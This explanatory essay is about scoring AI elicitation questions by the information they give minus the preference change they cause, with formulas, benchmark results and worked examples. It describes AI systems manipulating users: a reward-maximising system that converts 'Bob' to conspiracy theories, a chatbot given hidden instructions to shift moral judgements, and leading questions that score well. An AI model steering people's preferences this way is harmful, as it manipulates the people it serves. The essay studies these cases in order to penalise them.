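# Scoring elicitation questions by information gained and preference change induced

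## Choosing questions by the information they are expected to give

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions. A financial adviser does this when she asks a client about risk before building a portfolio, and a film service does it when it asks new customers which films they like. Increasingly, the questions come from a computer program, often one built on a large language model. The program can ask only a few before the person loses patience, so it needs a rule for choosing them. The usual rule is to score each candidate question by how much information the answer is expected to provide, then ask the one with the highest score.

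Choosing questions only by the information they are expected to give ignores that a question can change what a person wants as well as reveal it. For example, someone who never thought about who can read her messages may start to care about privacy because a program asked about it. A fuller score would credit a question for the information it gives and subtract a penalty for the change it causes. No published method seems to do all of this, though most of the parts exist separately, and the measure of information is the most developed.

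### From an answer to a belief

The asker is the system that chooses the questions, and the answerer is the person who answers them. The asker starts with a prior, which is a probability for each thing the answerer might want. The prior can come from data about other people or from a language model's guesses.

In an invented example, an asker needs to know whether a person puts privacy or convenience first when choosing a messaging app. It has no evidence yet, so its prior is even odds. It asks a neutral question, one whose wording favours neither answer. Because people hurry and misread, we assume that the answer matches the preference 80% of the time, whichever preference the person has.

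Bayes' rule turns the prior and the answer into a new belief, the posterior. Write $\theta$ for the preference, $q$ for the question and $y$ for the answer:

$$p(\theta \mid y, q) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta, q)\, p(\theta)}{p(y \mid q)}$$

The asker multiplies the prior probability of each preference by the chance that someone with that preference would give this answer, then rescales the products to add up to one. If the person answers "privacy", the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for privacy and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for convenience. Rescaling gives 0.8 and 0.2, so the asker now thinks the person is four times as likely to put privacy first as convenience.

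### Entropy and expected information gain

To compare questions, the asker needs a number for how uncertain it is. The standard one is entropy:

$$H[p(\theta)] = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta) \log_2 p(\theta)$$

With a base-2 logarithm, uncertainty is measured in bits. Even odds between two possibilities give 1 bit, certainty gives 0, and odds of 80 to 20 give 0.722. The answer "privacy" therefore cut the asker's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.722, an information gain of 0.278 bits.

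But the asker has to choose a question before hearing the answer. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* that the asker can average the gain over all possible answers, weighting each by its probability. This average is the expected information gain, which is how much the asker expects a question to reduce its uncertainty about the answerer's preferences. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trace the measure to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley on the information experiments provide. In the messaging case, either answer leaves the asker at 80 to 20, so the average is again 0.278 bits.

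The literature writes this quantity in three ways, which look quite different:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\, H[p(\theta \mid y, q)]$$

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H[p(y \mid q)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H[p(y \mid \theta, q)]$$

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid y, q)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The first line is the expected fall in entropy. The second is the mutual information between preference and answer, written as the answer's unpredictability minus the unpredictability that would remain if the asker already knew the preference. The third is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior.

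They are equal because all three are the same average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta, y}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(\theta, y \mid q)}{p(\theta)\, p(y \mid q)}\right]$$

Bayes' rule lets us simplify the fraction in two ways. The form $p(\theta \mid y, q)/p(\theta)$ gives the first line if we average the numerator and denominator separately, and the third if we average answer by answer. The form $p(y \mid \theta, q)/p(y \mid q)$ gives the second line.

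The two calculations give the same result. The two answers are equally likely in advance, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which one will be given. Of that, 0.722 bits is noise that would remain even if the asker knew the preference, which leaves 0.278 bits. The divergence of 80/20 from 50/50 is 0.8 log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.4, which is also 0.278 bits.

The two measures are equal on average but can differ for a single answer. Suppose the person has answered "privacy" and the asker puts a second question of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's. If the answer is now "convenience", the asker returns to even odds and its entropy rises by 0.278 bits, while the divergence is 0.322 bits. Averaged over both possible answers, each measure gives 0.182 bits. This is less than the first question's average because the asker already considers one preference more likely.

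The second line matters when answers are noisy. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, study robots that learn what a person wants by showing two movements and asking which is better. A robot unsure how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, could ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is preferable. This question splits the possible speeds in half, but nobody can answer it. An older criterion, which scores a question by how many hypotheses its answer should eliminate, rates such questions highly and gives its top score to a choice between two identical movements. Expected information gain gives that choice zero, because all the uncertainty about the answer comes from noise.

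Bits measure how much the asker learns, but not how useful that information is. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter, who can gain one bit from learning whether a candidate is willing to relocate and also one bit from learning whether she chooses coffee or tea. A designer can partly address this by limiting $\theta$ to the preferences that matter to the task, or can score questions by the expected value of the information to a later decision.

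### How language models do the calculation

The formula requires a list of preferences the person might have, a list of questions, and the probability of each answer given each preference. Designers used to build these by hand for each application. A language model can supply them for almost any subject.

*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) is an early demonstration with GPT-4, in which a simulated shopper wants one of ten similar products. The model proposes eight yes/no questions, judges which answers would fit each product's description, and asks the question with the lowest expected remaining entropy. Over 150 such tasks, this method did better after three questions than GPT-4 did after four when simply told to ask questions. The paper treats the first and third forms above as rival objectives and shows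 that they are equivalent in its setting, where every product starts out equally likely. With exact Bayesian updating, they are equivalent for any prior.

That design was limited because it used a short, closed list of targets and assumed that answers contain no noise. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) drops both simplifications. Its loop works as follows.

1. The language model writes a varied set of guesses about the target, such as descriptions of a person's taste in films. It throws out guesses that clash with earlier answers and treats the rest as equally likely.
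2. It proposes a set of candidate multiple-choice questions.
3. For every pair of question and guess, it simulates the reply: supposing this guess were true, how probable is each answer?
4. The program computes the expected information gain of each question from those probabilities, using the second form.
5. It asks the question with the highest score, adds the answer to the record and starts again.

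Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a game of guessing a famous man born in the twentieth century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain even if the asker knew who he was, so the question scores 0.80. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as unpredictable, at 0.89 bits, but 0.88 of those would remain, so that question scores about 0.01.

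In tests on 20 Questions, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) identified the right animal in 45% of games when told only to ask informative questions, and in 93% with the loop. For celebrities, the figures were 45% and 86%. The explicit arithmetic matters, because when the same model saw the same candidate questions and picked the one it judged most informative, it reached only 70% for animals and 50% for celebrities. The loop also led to better recommendations in a test with five questions about film tastes, put to 200 simulated users, but its advantage over plain prompting was smaller than in the guessing game.

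Simulating all those replies takes computing time at every turn. One remedy is to train the model on the score, so that it learns to ask high-gain questions directly. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024) uses pairs of better and worse questions for this training. Hartmann and colleagues use expected information gain as a reward in reinforcement learning, and report a running cost more than 25 times lower than BED-LLM's.

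*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that chooses its questions without a language model. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, and CAPE learns such correlations beforehand from complete preference profiles. It asks a new user how much they care about the most informative of 15 fixed criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, then uses the answer to update its predictions for all the others. CAPE asks about formal definitions next if the user rejects a conversational tone, and about humour if they welcome it. After five questions, a language model writes a response to suit the predicted profile.

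Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on simulated users with four kinds of problem. On their scale, a response written with no knowledge of the user's preferences scores 0, and one written from the user's full profile scores 100.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask informative questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
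| Average preferences of the population, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE scores highest in every column, but asking nothing and assuming that the user is average (third row) already scores between 72 and 82, so CAPE's five questions add four to six points. Much of that gain comes from the learned correlations. Choosing questions adaptively instead of at random reduced the number of questions needed by about a sixth. The results are also weak evidence for measuring information in bits, because the version of CAPE that produced them defines information gain as a reduction in the variance of its predictions. On some problem sets, it may have used a simpler rule and asked about whatever its predictions were least certain about. The ablations in BED-LLM are better evidence for expected information gain itself.

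Any such score is also only as accurate as the asker's model of the answerer. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns investors' preferences by choosing, from several types of question, the one with the highest expected information gain. In tests on five simulated investors, the system found good portfolios within about five questions. Its recommendations for some investors then got worse, which the paper attributes to late questions that scored well but disturbed a belief that was already accurate.

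### The preference that stays put

Every formula above uses a single symbol $\theta$ for what the person wants before, during and after the question. Piriyakulkij and colleagues write this assumption as $p(x \mid q) = p(x)$, where $x$ is the product the shopper wants. This means that learning which question was asked, without the answer, does not change the probability of $x$. Choudhury and colleagues likewise require that the asker's current beliefs do not depend on the question it is about to ask. The assumption holds in a game of 20 Questions because asking a question does not change the object being guessed. Applied to a person's preferences, it becomes a factual claim that being asked a question does not change what they want.

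These methods cannot detect whether the claim is false. BED-LLM discards any guess that contradicts an earlier answer, so if a person changes her mind partway through, her earlier answers can rule out what she now wants. The experiments could not have exposed this problem, because their simulated respondents answer from preferences that the experimenters fixed in advance. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users' preferences may change, which their evaluation does not test. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) lists a static preference vector for each user among its limitations.

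Some recent work allows preferences to change. *AcCoRD* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that covers several kinds of preference change during a task, whereas earlier benchmarks kept preferences fixed. *Beyond expert users* (2026) goes further and argues that agents should help people construct preferences they do not yet have. Its simulated shopper acquires new preferences during the conversation, partly from the assistant's clarifying questions, so the questions help shape the preferences the assistant is trying to measure.

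## What it means for a question to change a preference

An asker that penalises questions for changing what people want must define that change. Several other things resemble it, and an asker that mistook them for a change in preference would penalise the wrong questions.

### Changes that look like influence

A question can change the asker's belief about a preference without changing the preference itself. In the messaging example, the answer "privacy" changed the asker's belief, but the person may have put privacy first for years. Expected information gain measures only the change in the asker's belief, even in its third form, where "how far the posterior has moved from the prior" could be mistaken for a description of persuasion. A very informative question may leave the person's preference unchanged, and she may change her mind even when the asker could already predict her answer and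 so gained no information.

A different answer does not prove a different preference either. At the example's 80% accuracy, someone whose preference never moves, and who answers the same question twice with independent errors, will contradict herself 32% of the time. The way rating scales are scored can also create an apparent change. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults fill in a values questionnaire three times in a session, and most of them talked to a language model partway through. After the conversation, participants rated concern for others much as before and rated the questionnaire as a whole a little higher. Because the scoring method subtracts each person's average rating, their concern for others appeared to fall. Real changes happen too, and even making a choice can shift a preference (choice-induced preference change), but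 two answers that disagree are weak evidence of a real change.

A preference can also change because a belief changes. Suppose someone picks an app because she thinks its owner cannot read her messages, then switches when she learns that the owner can. She still cares about the same things. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes preferences, which rest on our current understanding of the options, from values, which are what we really care about.

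Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, agree that it would be strange to say that what someone wants has changed when only their beliefs have, but they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the two in practice. Methods that learn preferences from choices or ratings also pick up beliefs, moods and biases, so the paper uses $\theta$ for a person's whole "cognitive state". An asker therefore has to specify whether its $\theta$ stands for a preference between apps or for the value beneath it, because the same question can change one and leave the other alone.

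Some changes are real but brief. Rahman and colleagues gave each participant three dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when his partner likes the current one. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma and then filled in part of the values questionnaire. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The models had instructions not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. Even so, the people who chatted moved towards personal interests and away from social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more than those who read. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model, the difference had almost disappeared. Chatting took about four minutes longer than reading, so extra time to think may explain some of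 the effect.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which changes in moral judgement lasted at least two weeks. The 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings barely moved after conversations about non-moral matters. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that they ruled this out as the explanation.

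The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why one change faded and the other did not, though the instruction to persuade is an obvious possible explanation. Neither tested the effect of a single question. Even a temporary change matters to an asker, because an answer given while it lasts records a preference that the person may not have tomorrow. If the person also makes her decision during that time, she may have to live with the result long after the change has faded.

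### Influence as a difference from a baseline

Carroll and colleagues argue that one can say a system influenced someone only relative to a baseline. Their baseline is the course her preferences would have taken if the system had done nothing. That course is uncertain, so they describe it with probabilities. By their definition, a system influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the different courses her preferences might take.

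This definition covers a system's behaviour as a whole and gives a yes or a no. Scoring questions one at a time requires an amount. A natural extension, which goes beyond their paper, is

$$I_b(q) = d\big(P(\theta_t \mid q),\; P(\theta_t \mid b)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the baseline, the course of events we compare with asking the question $q$. The preference at time $t$ is $\theta_t$, and $d$ is a measure of distance between two probability distributions. The formula includes time because a temporary change gives a large influence after a minute and none after a week. If the preference is a single number and we know its value in each case, $d$ can be the difference between the two values. But nobody can observe both cases, since the same person cannot both hear a question and not hear it, so influence always has to be estimated.

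### Three baselines

How much a question changes a preference depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In another invented case, a person starts a conversation about messaging apps by giving privacy a weight of 40 out of 100. She has just heard about a data leak and is still thinking it over, so she would reach 50 within a few minutes without being asked anything. A neutral question would make her think harder and reach 55. A question that leads towards privacy would take her to 65, and one that leads towards convenience would keep her at 40.

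| What the asker does | Weight on privacy afterwards | Influence measured from starting preferences | Influence measured from no question | Influence measured from a neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 50 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Asks a neutral question | 55 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Leads towards privacy | 65 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Leads towards convenience | 40 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

The question that leads towards convenience has no influence when measured from her starting preferences, because she ends where she began. The other two baselines show that it stopped a change already under way. An asker that used starting preferences as its baseline would favour questions like this one, which keep people from changing their minds.

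Researchers who try to limit the side effects of AI systems met this problem earlier, when they had to define an undisturbed environment. One option is to use the environment's starting state as the baseline. This is easy to do, but it counts every natural change as a side effect, as *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) notes. An agent penalized for side effects then has a reason to prevent natural changes, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) calls interference. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, sets the starting-state baseline aside because it would keep the world from changing.

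The no-question baseline counts only the change that a question adds. In a dialogue with several questions, this baseline has two versions. The asker can compare the person's preference with what it would be if the asker had never asked anything, or with what it would be if the asker stopped now. Suppose a leading question has already moved her preference from 50 to 65. Under the never-asked version, a follow-up that moves it back to 50 has no influence, and leaving it at 65 counts as an influence of 15. Under the stop-now version, moving it back counts as 15 and leaving it at 65 counts as 0.

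Side-effects researchers call such a push offsetting, and devised the stop-now version to remove the incentive for it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) reports an argument that offsetting is often desirable. This applies to questions too, since an asker that has misled someone should correct the false belief. The same paper warns that doing nothing is not always safe. Someone who wrongly believes that her app is private remains exposed if the asker says nothing.

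Using a neutral question as the baseline compares the tested question with something else the asker could have said, which isolates the effect of wording and content. But a neutral question may have its own influence, 5 points in this case, which the baseline hides. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues has the same limit. Its comparison group read an AI-written text, so the result measures what chatting adds to reading, but not the effect of the reading itself. The readers' values also moved, about a third as far as those of the people who chatted and in a different direction. The text, the dilemmas or the questionnaire could have caused this shift.

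The stop-now version seems the best default for choosing the next question, because it treats asking nothing as an option. The neutral question suits experiments in which the researcher has to ask everyone something. Carroll and colleagues admit that "doing nothing" is hard to define for many systems. A recommender, for example, always has to show something. Doing nothing is easier to define for an asker, which can skip a question, but someone still has to estimate what the person would have thought about instead.

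### Preferences that did not exist before

So far there has always been a preference to change. But someone buying her first hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, and so have no preference about it. The simulated shopper in *Beyond expert users* follows a model of this situation called CoPref. The model keeps a list of the product features about which the shopper has formed a preference. The list starts short, and what the assistant must do to lengthen it depends on the feature:

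- Search features, such as price or size, need only a question, because the shopper already knows what she wants.
- Experience features need examples. She can tell whether she likes a style once she sees it.
- Credence features need an explanation. Few people can choose between viscose and lyocell until someone tells them the difference.

To check the model, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features, from price to shoulder style. Participants could answer, say they did not care, or say they were unsure and request either examples or an explanation. Everyone was unsure about at least one feature. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases where they requested examples and 75% of cases where they requested an explanation. They needed help with different features, and only gender fell into the same category for everyone.

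These figures show that people will state a preference after help, but not that they have formed one. Any written reply counted as a stated preference unless it was blank or the person chose "I don't care". The researchers didn't check later whether the preferences had lasted, and they had no comparison group that answered a second time without help. Their sample was small and mostly young, and they recruited it by word of mouth.

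CoShop, a benchmark built on CoPref, has 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper wants one particular item, which a real customer bought or rated highly. An assistant talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences she has formed by that point. The researchers tested five models, all older than today's leading ones.

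| Model | Preferences formed (clothes / films / books) | Right item chosen (clothes / films / books) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% / 28% / 24% | 56% / 21% / 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54% / 40% / 38% | 42% / 46% / 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% / 24% / 25% | 37% / 35% / 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% / 19% / 18% | 33% / 15% / 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% / 21% / 19% | 26% / 23% / 8% |

The stronger models rarely had difficulty finding the items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94% when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, against 28% here. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% when a question was enough to bring out any preference, and 28% when some features needed examples or explanations. It often ended the conversation early to search, while GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model, used all its turns and showed the most examples. None of the five models gave explanations unprompted, so the shoppers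 never formed preferences about credence features. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's item descriptions with complete ones raised the share of preferences formed from 44% to 61%, and the share of right choices from 36% to 46%.

An assistant that leaves people's preferences alone does badly on this benchmark, so an influence penalty applied without exceptions would make an assistant perform worse. But CoPref cannot show when the penalty would be justified, because it fixes the shopper's preferences in advance. Once she becomes aware of a feature, she wants whatever her target item has, so the assistant can affect whether she forms a preference but not which one. CoPref also assumes that a single example or explanation is enough for her to form a preference, and that she never revises it. In practice, an explanation can also affect which preference she forms. A boot buyer may want deep lugs if the explanation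 dwells on grip, or shallow ones if it dwells on weight.

The definition of influence can cover new preferences if $\theta$ includes "no opinion". Every newly formed preference then counts as influence when influence is measured from starting preferences. This is accurate but does not help an asker choose between explanations. Comparing an explanation with other fair explanations of the same feature would be more useful. If the buyer would have wanted deep lugs after any of them, the asker's choice of words had little effect on the preference. This comparison is a suggestion and does not come from the CoPref work.

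### Which preferences should judge the change

Whether a change is a cost depends on who judges it, and a person may judge it differently before and after. To study this, Carroll and colleagues use a model they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system acts step by step, each action affects what state the world is in next, and one unchanging rule assigns a reward to each step. In the dynamic version, the rule belongs to a person and can change, partly because of what the system does:

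$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states, $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person might be in, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the system. $\mathcal{T}$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and the person's next cognitive state. $R_\theta$ is the reward a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would assign to an action.

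The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently gives doing nothing 10 points and conspiracy content −100. If the system shows him conspiracy content, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives more of it 100 points. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the points Bob gives in each round. Over two rounds, conspiracy content earns −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three rounds, the totals are 100 and 30, so a system that plans three or more rounds ahead will convert him.

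Changing whose judgment counts prevents this in some versions but creates other problems. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even when planning one round ahead |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Resists later changes of mind, yet can still cause harmful ones |
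| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have become without the system | Cannot help him improve on that course, and can still cause harmful changes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with all influence ruled out | Often leaves the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with the future ignored | Allows harmful influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
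| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the designer choosing well |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must find the outcome at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The flaw in the initial-reward objective is the least obvious, because serving a person's original wishes might seem to give a system no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would come to hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there after he has stopped wanting it.

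They conclude that all eight objectives either lead to undesirable influence or are too cautious. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The analysis also assumes exact knowledge of how preferences change, which real systems would have to estimate.

Another example from Carroll and colleagues shows that better estimates would not remove the difficulty. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad she was nudged and wants more nudges, even for times when she will be tired. Carroll and colleagues assign her two states the same numbers as Bob's, so the two cases are mathematically identical. Yet many people who would object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana.

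A penalty computed only from the size of a change must therefore be the same for Bob and Diana. To tell them apart, an asker needs other information, such as how the change came about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition as ways preferences change. A designer might penalise some of these and spare others, or define a set of "safe shifts" and penalise only departures from it. The asker could also consult the person's wishes about her own preferences, such as a smoker's wish that she did not want cigarettes. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, give such wishes a central place, and distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their model cannot explicitly represent these wishes.

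### Three questions with the same influence

Suppose a person would give privacy a weight of 50 if asked nothing, and 65 after being asked any one of three questions. Under the definition, each question has an influence of 15 points, but the three should not get the same penalty.

The asker might say, "With so many companies reading people's messages, wouldn't you feel safer with a private app?" This leading question gives her nothing she can check and makes it awkward to say no, so the full penalty seems right. Even if the effect wears off by the next day, her answer will have misled the asker.

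Or it might say, "The owner of this app can read your messages. Does that matter to you?" If $\theta$ is her preference between apps, the influence is 15. If $\theta$ is how much she minds strangers reading her messages, the influence is zero, because only a belief has changed. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models can disempower their users, does not count a change in values as distortion if it follows from correcting a factual misunderstanding. An exemption like this should require that the fact is true and that the asker doesn't pick facts from only one side, since an asker that mentions every privacy risk and none of the inconveniences can lead someone without saying anything false.

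The third question is "Which of your messages would you least like a stranger to read?" She thinks about it, gives privacy more weight, and says a month later that this is what she really cares about. *Who's in Charge?* would exempt this too, either because the question helped her put into words a value she already held or because she adopted a new view after thinking it over. The influence figure is the same in both cases.

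Her later approval is some evidence that the change was good for her, but it comes from the person the question changed, and Bob the conspiracy theorist also approves of his conversion. A stricter test would be to ask her beforehand whether she wants questions that might make her reconsider her preferences, and to waive the penalty only if she agrees then and still approves later. Like ParetoUD, this test requires the earlier and later person to agree, so it can be too cautious, as it would be for Diana, who would say no if asked on the sofa.

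## Combining information and influence in one score

Suppose an asker has two numbers for every question it might ask. One is the information it expects to gain, and the other is an estimate of the question's influence, excluding any changes the designer has chosen to exempt. The asker still needs a rule for choosing a question from these numbers. At least four rules are possible, each adapted from an existing method for choosing questions.

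### Four ways to score a question

The simplest rule subtracts an influence penalty from expected information gain:

$$S(q) = \mathrm{EIG}(q) - \lambda\, I(q)$$

The exchange rate λ is the number of bits of information the asker will give up to avoid one unit of influence. If $I(q)$ is the probability that the question changes the person's preference and λ = 2, the asker will give up 0.2 bits to avoid a one-in-ten chance of changing it.

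A cap needs no exchange rate. The designer sets a limit $\kappa$, and the asker picks the most informative question that stays within it:

$$\max_q\ \mathrm{EIG}(q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(q) \le \kappa$$

The designer can state the limit in plain terms, such as "no question with more than a 10% chance of changing someone's mind". But influence below the limit carries no penalty, so the asker would accept a 9% chance of changing someone's mind to gain an extra hundredth of a bit of information. A limit on each question also lets small amounts of influence add up over a dialogue.

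A score can penalize influence along with other properties of a question. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty $c(q)$ from each question's information gain. The penalty can reflect how long the person needs to answer, how many similar questions she has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. Subtracting influence as well gives the score $\mathrm{EIG}(q) - c(q) - \lambda I(q)$.

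The cost approach uses the same arithmetic as a penalty but adds a stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues prove that their robot should stop asking if and only if the best available question has a negative score. An asker that followed this rule would stop when it had little left to learn or when every remaining question was too likely to change the person. Their robot learns fixed preferences, though, and even then the rule may end the questioning too early. As Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) point out in *Active Inference with People*, a guide to experiments that adapt to each participant, a short series of questions can be worth asking even if its first question isn't worth asking alone. They suggest that an experimenter could instead continue until the remaining uncertainty falls below a set level.

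The last option changes what the asker is trying to learn. Write $\theta_0$ for the pre-question preference and $\theta_1$ for the post-question preference. If the two can differ, an answer may carry different amounts of information about each, and the asker could count only the information about $\theta_0$:

$$S(q) = \mathrm{MI}(\theta_0;\, y \mid q)$$

MI stands for mutual information. The hope is that a question that changes people's preferences will weaken the link between their answers and what they wanted before, and so score lower without any λ. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) is a precedent for narrowing the target in this way. Its method asks clinicians to compare pairs of patient outcomes, and picks the comparison that should reveal most about one quantity, the effect of a treatment as judged by the clinicians' preferences.

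### A leading question with a good score

We can apply these rules to the messaging example, where the asker again starts at even odds and the neutral question gives 0.278 bits. We assume that the neutral question changes nobody's preference.

The alternative is a leading question that first persuades 30% of convenience-first people to put privacy first. It then draws clearer answers, 95% of which match what the person wants at that moment, compared with 80% for the neutral question. These figures are invented.

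An asker that assumes fixed preferences scores the leading question only on its clearer answers. At even odds, the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty, of which 0.286 bits is noise, so the question scores 0.714 bits.

That figure is too high because the question has changed the odds that a person puts privacy first. The original 50% still do, and so do 30% of the other 50%, for a total of 65%. The share who answer "privacy" is 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 63.5%, so the answer has an entropy of 0.9467 bits. Subtracting the 0.2864 bits of noise leaves 0.660 bits of information about the post-question preference.

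The answer gives less information about the pre-question preference. People who put privacy first all along still answer "privacy" 95% of the time. People who used to put convenience first now answer "privacy" 32% of the time (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05), mostly because some of them now put privacy first. Knowing the pre-question preference would still leave an average of 0.5954 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so the information gain is 0.351 bits.

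The probability that the question changes a person's preference is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The two questions tie when the exchange rate equals the leading question's advantage in bits divided by 0.15.

| Information that the asker counts | Leading question | Neutral question | Neutral question wins if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain computed as if preferences were fixed | 0.714 bits | 0.278 bits | 2.9 |
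| True gain about the post-question preference | 0.660 bits | 0.278 bits | 2.5 |
| True gain about the pre-question preference | 0.351 bits | 0.278 bits | 0.49 |

If the score measures information about people's preferences before the question, a much smaller penalty is enough, but with no penalty the leading question still scores higher. Its answers are clearer, which more than offsets the confusion it causes by converting some people. The neutral question would reveal more about what people originally wanted only if the leading question converted more than about 39% of convenience-first people. The asker therefore needs a penalty or a cap in addition to the changed target.

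The example also shows that information gain needs a careful definition, because the expected fall in entropy equals the mutual information only if the question doesn't change the preference. Before the leading question, the asker has 1 bit of uncertainty about what the person wants. After the answer, it has 0.274 bits on average. The answer supplied only 0.660 bits of this 0.726-bit fall. The other 0.066 bits come from the conversions, which make people's preferences more alike and so easier to predict.

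In the extreme case, a question that converts everyone to the same preference reduces the asker's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0 before anyone has answered. This question gets the maximum score if the score is based on the fall in uncertainty, but zero if it is based on mutual information. Continuing to ask questions until uncertainty is low enough has the same weakness, because converting people also lowers uncertainty.

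Penalties and caps can pick different questions. Suppose a third, mildly leading question gives 0.45 bits about the post-question preference and has a 0.10 probability of changing it. A cap of 0.12 on that probability selects this question, but no exchange rate λ does. The question beats the neutral one only if λ is below 1.7, and the strongly leading one only if λ is above 4.2. As λ rises, an asker using a penalty switches directly from the strongly leading question to the neutral one. If only the strongly leading question were left, an asker with λ = 5 would score it at 0.660 − 0.75 = −0.09 and stop asking.

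### How to measure the size of a change

The probability of change is easy to explain, but it counts a slight shift the same as a complete reversal. It also needs a short list of distinct preferences. If the preference is a weight out of 100, almost any question will change it at least slightly, so the probability of change will be close to 1.

Another measure is the distance between the predicted distributions of preferences after the question and at baseline. In the example these are 65/35 and 50/50, so the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.15. This equals the probability of change because everyone who changes moves in the same direction. In general, total variation gives only the minimum share of people who must have changed. If the question also turned 30% of privacy-first people towards convenience, the split would stay at 50/50 and the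 distance would be zero, although 30% of people had changed. The asker can avoid this by computing the distance separately for each starting preference and averaging the results, which gives 0.30.

A third measure is how much the person loses, judged by the preferences she held before the question. Suppose someone who values convenience most would have given the convenient app 10 points and the private app 4. If the question changes her preference and she installs the private app, she loses 6 points. Someone who would have given the two apps 10 and 9 loses only 1. This fits the intuition that swaying someone who was nearly indifferent matters less.

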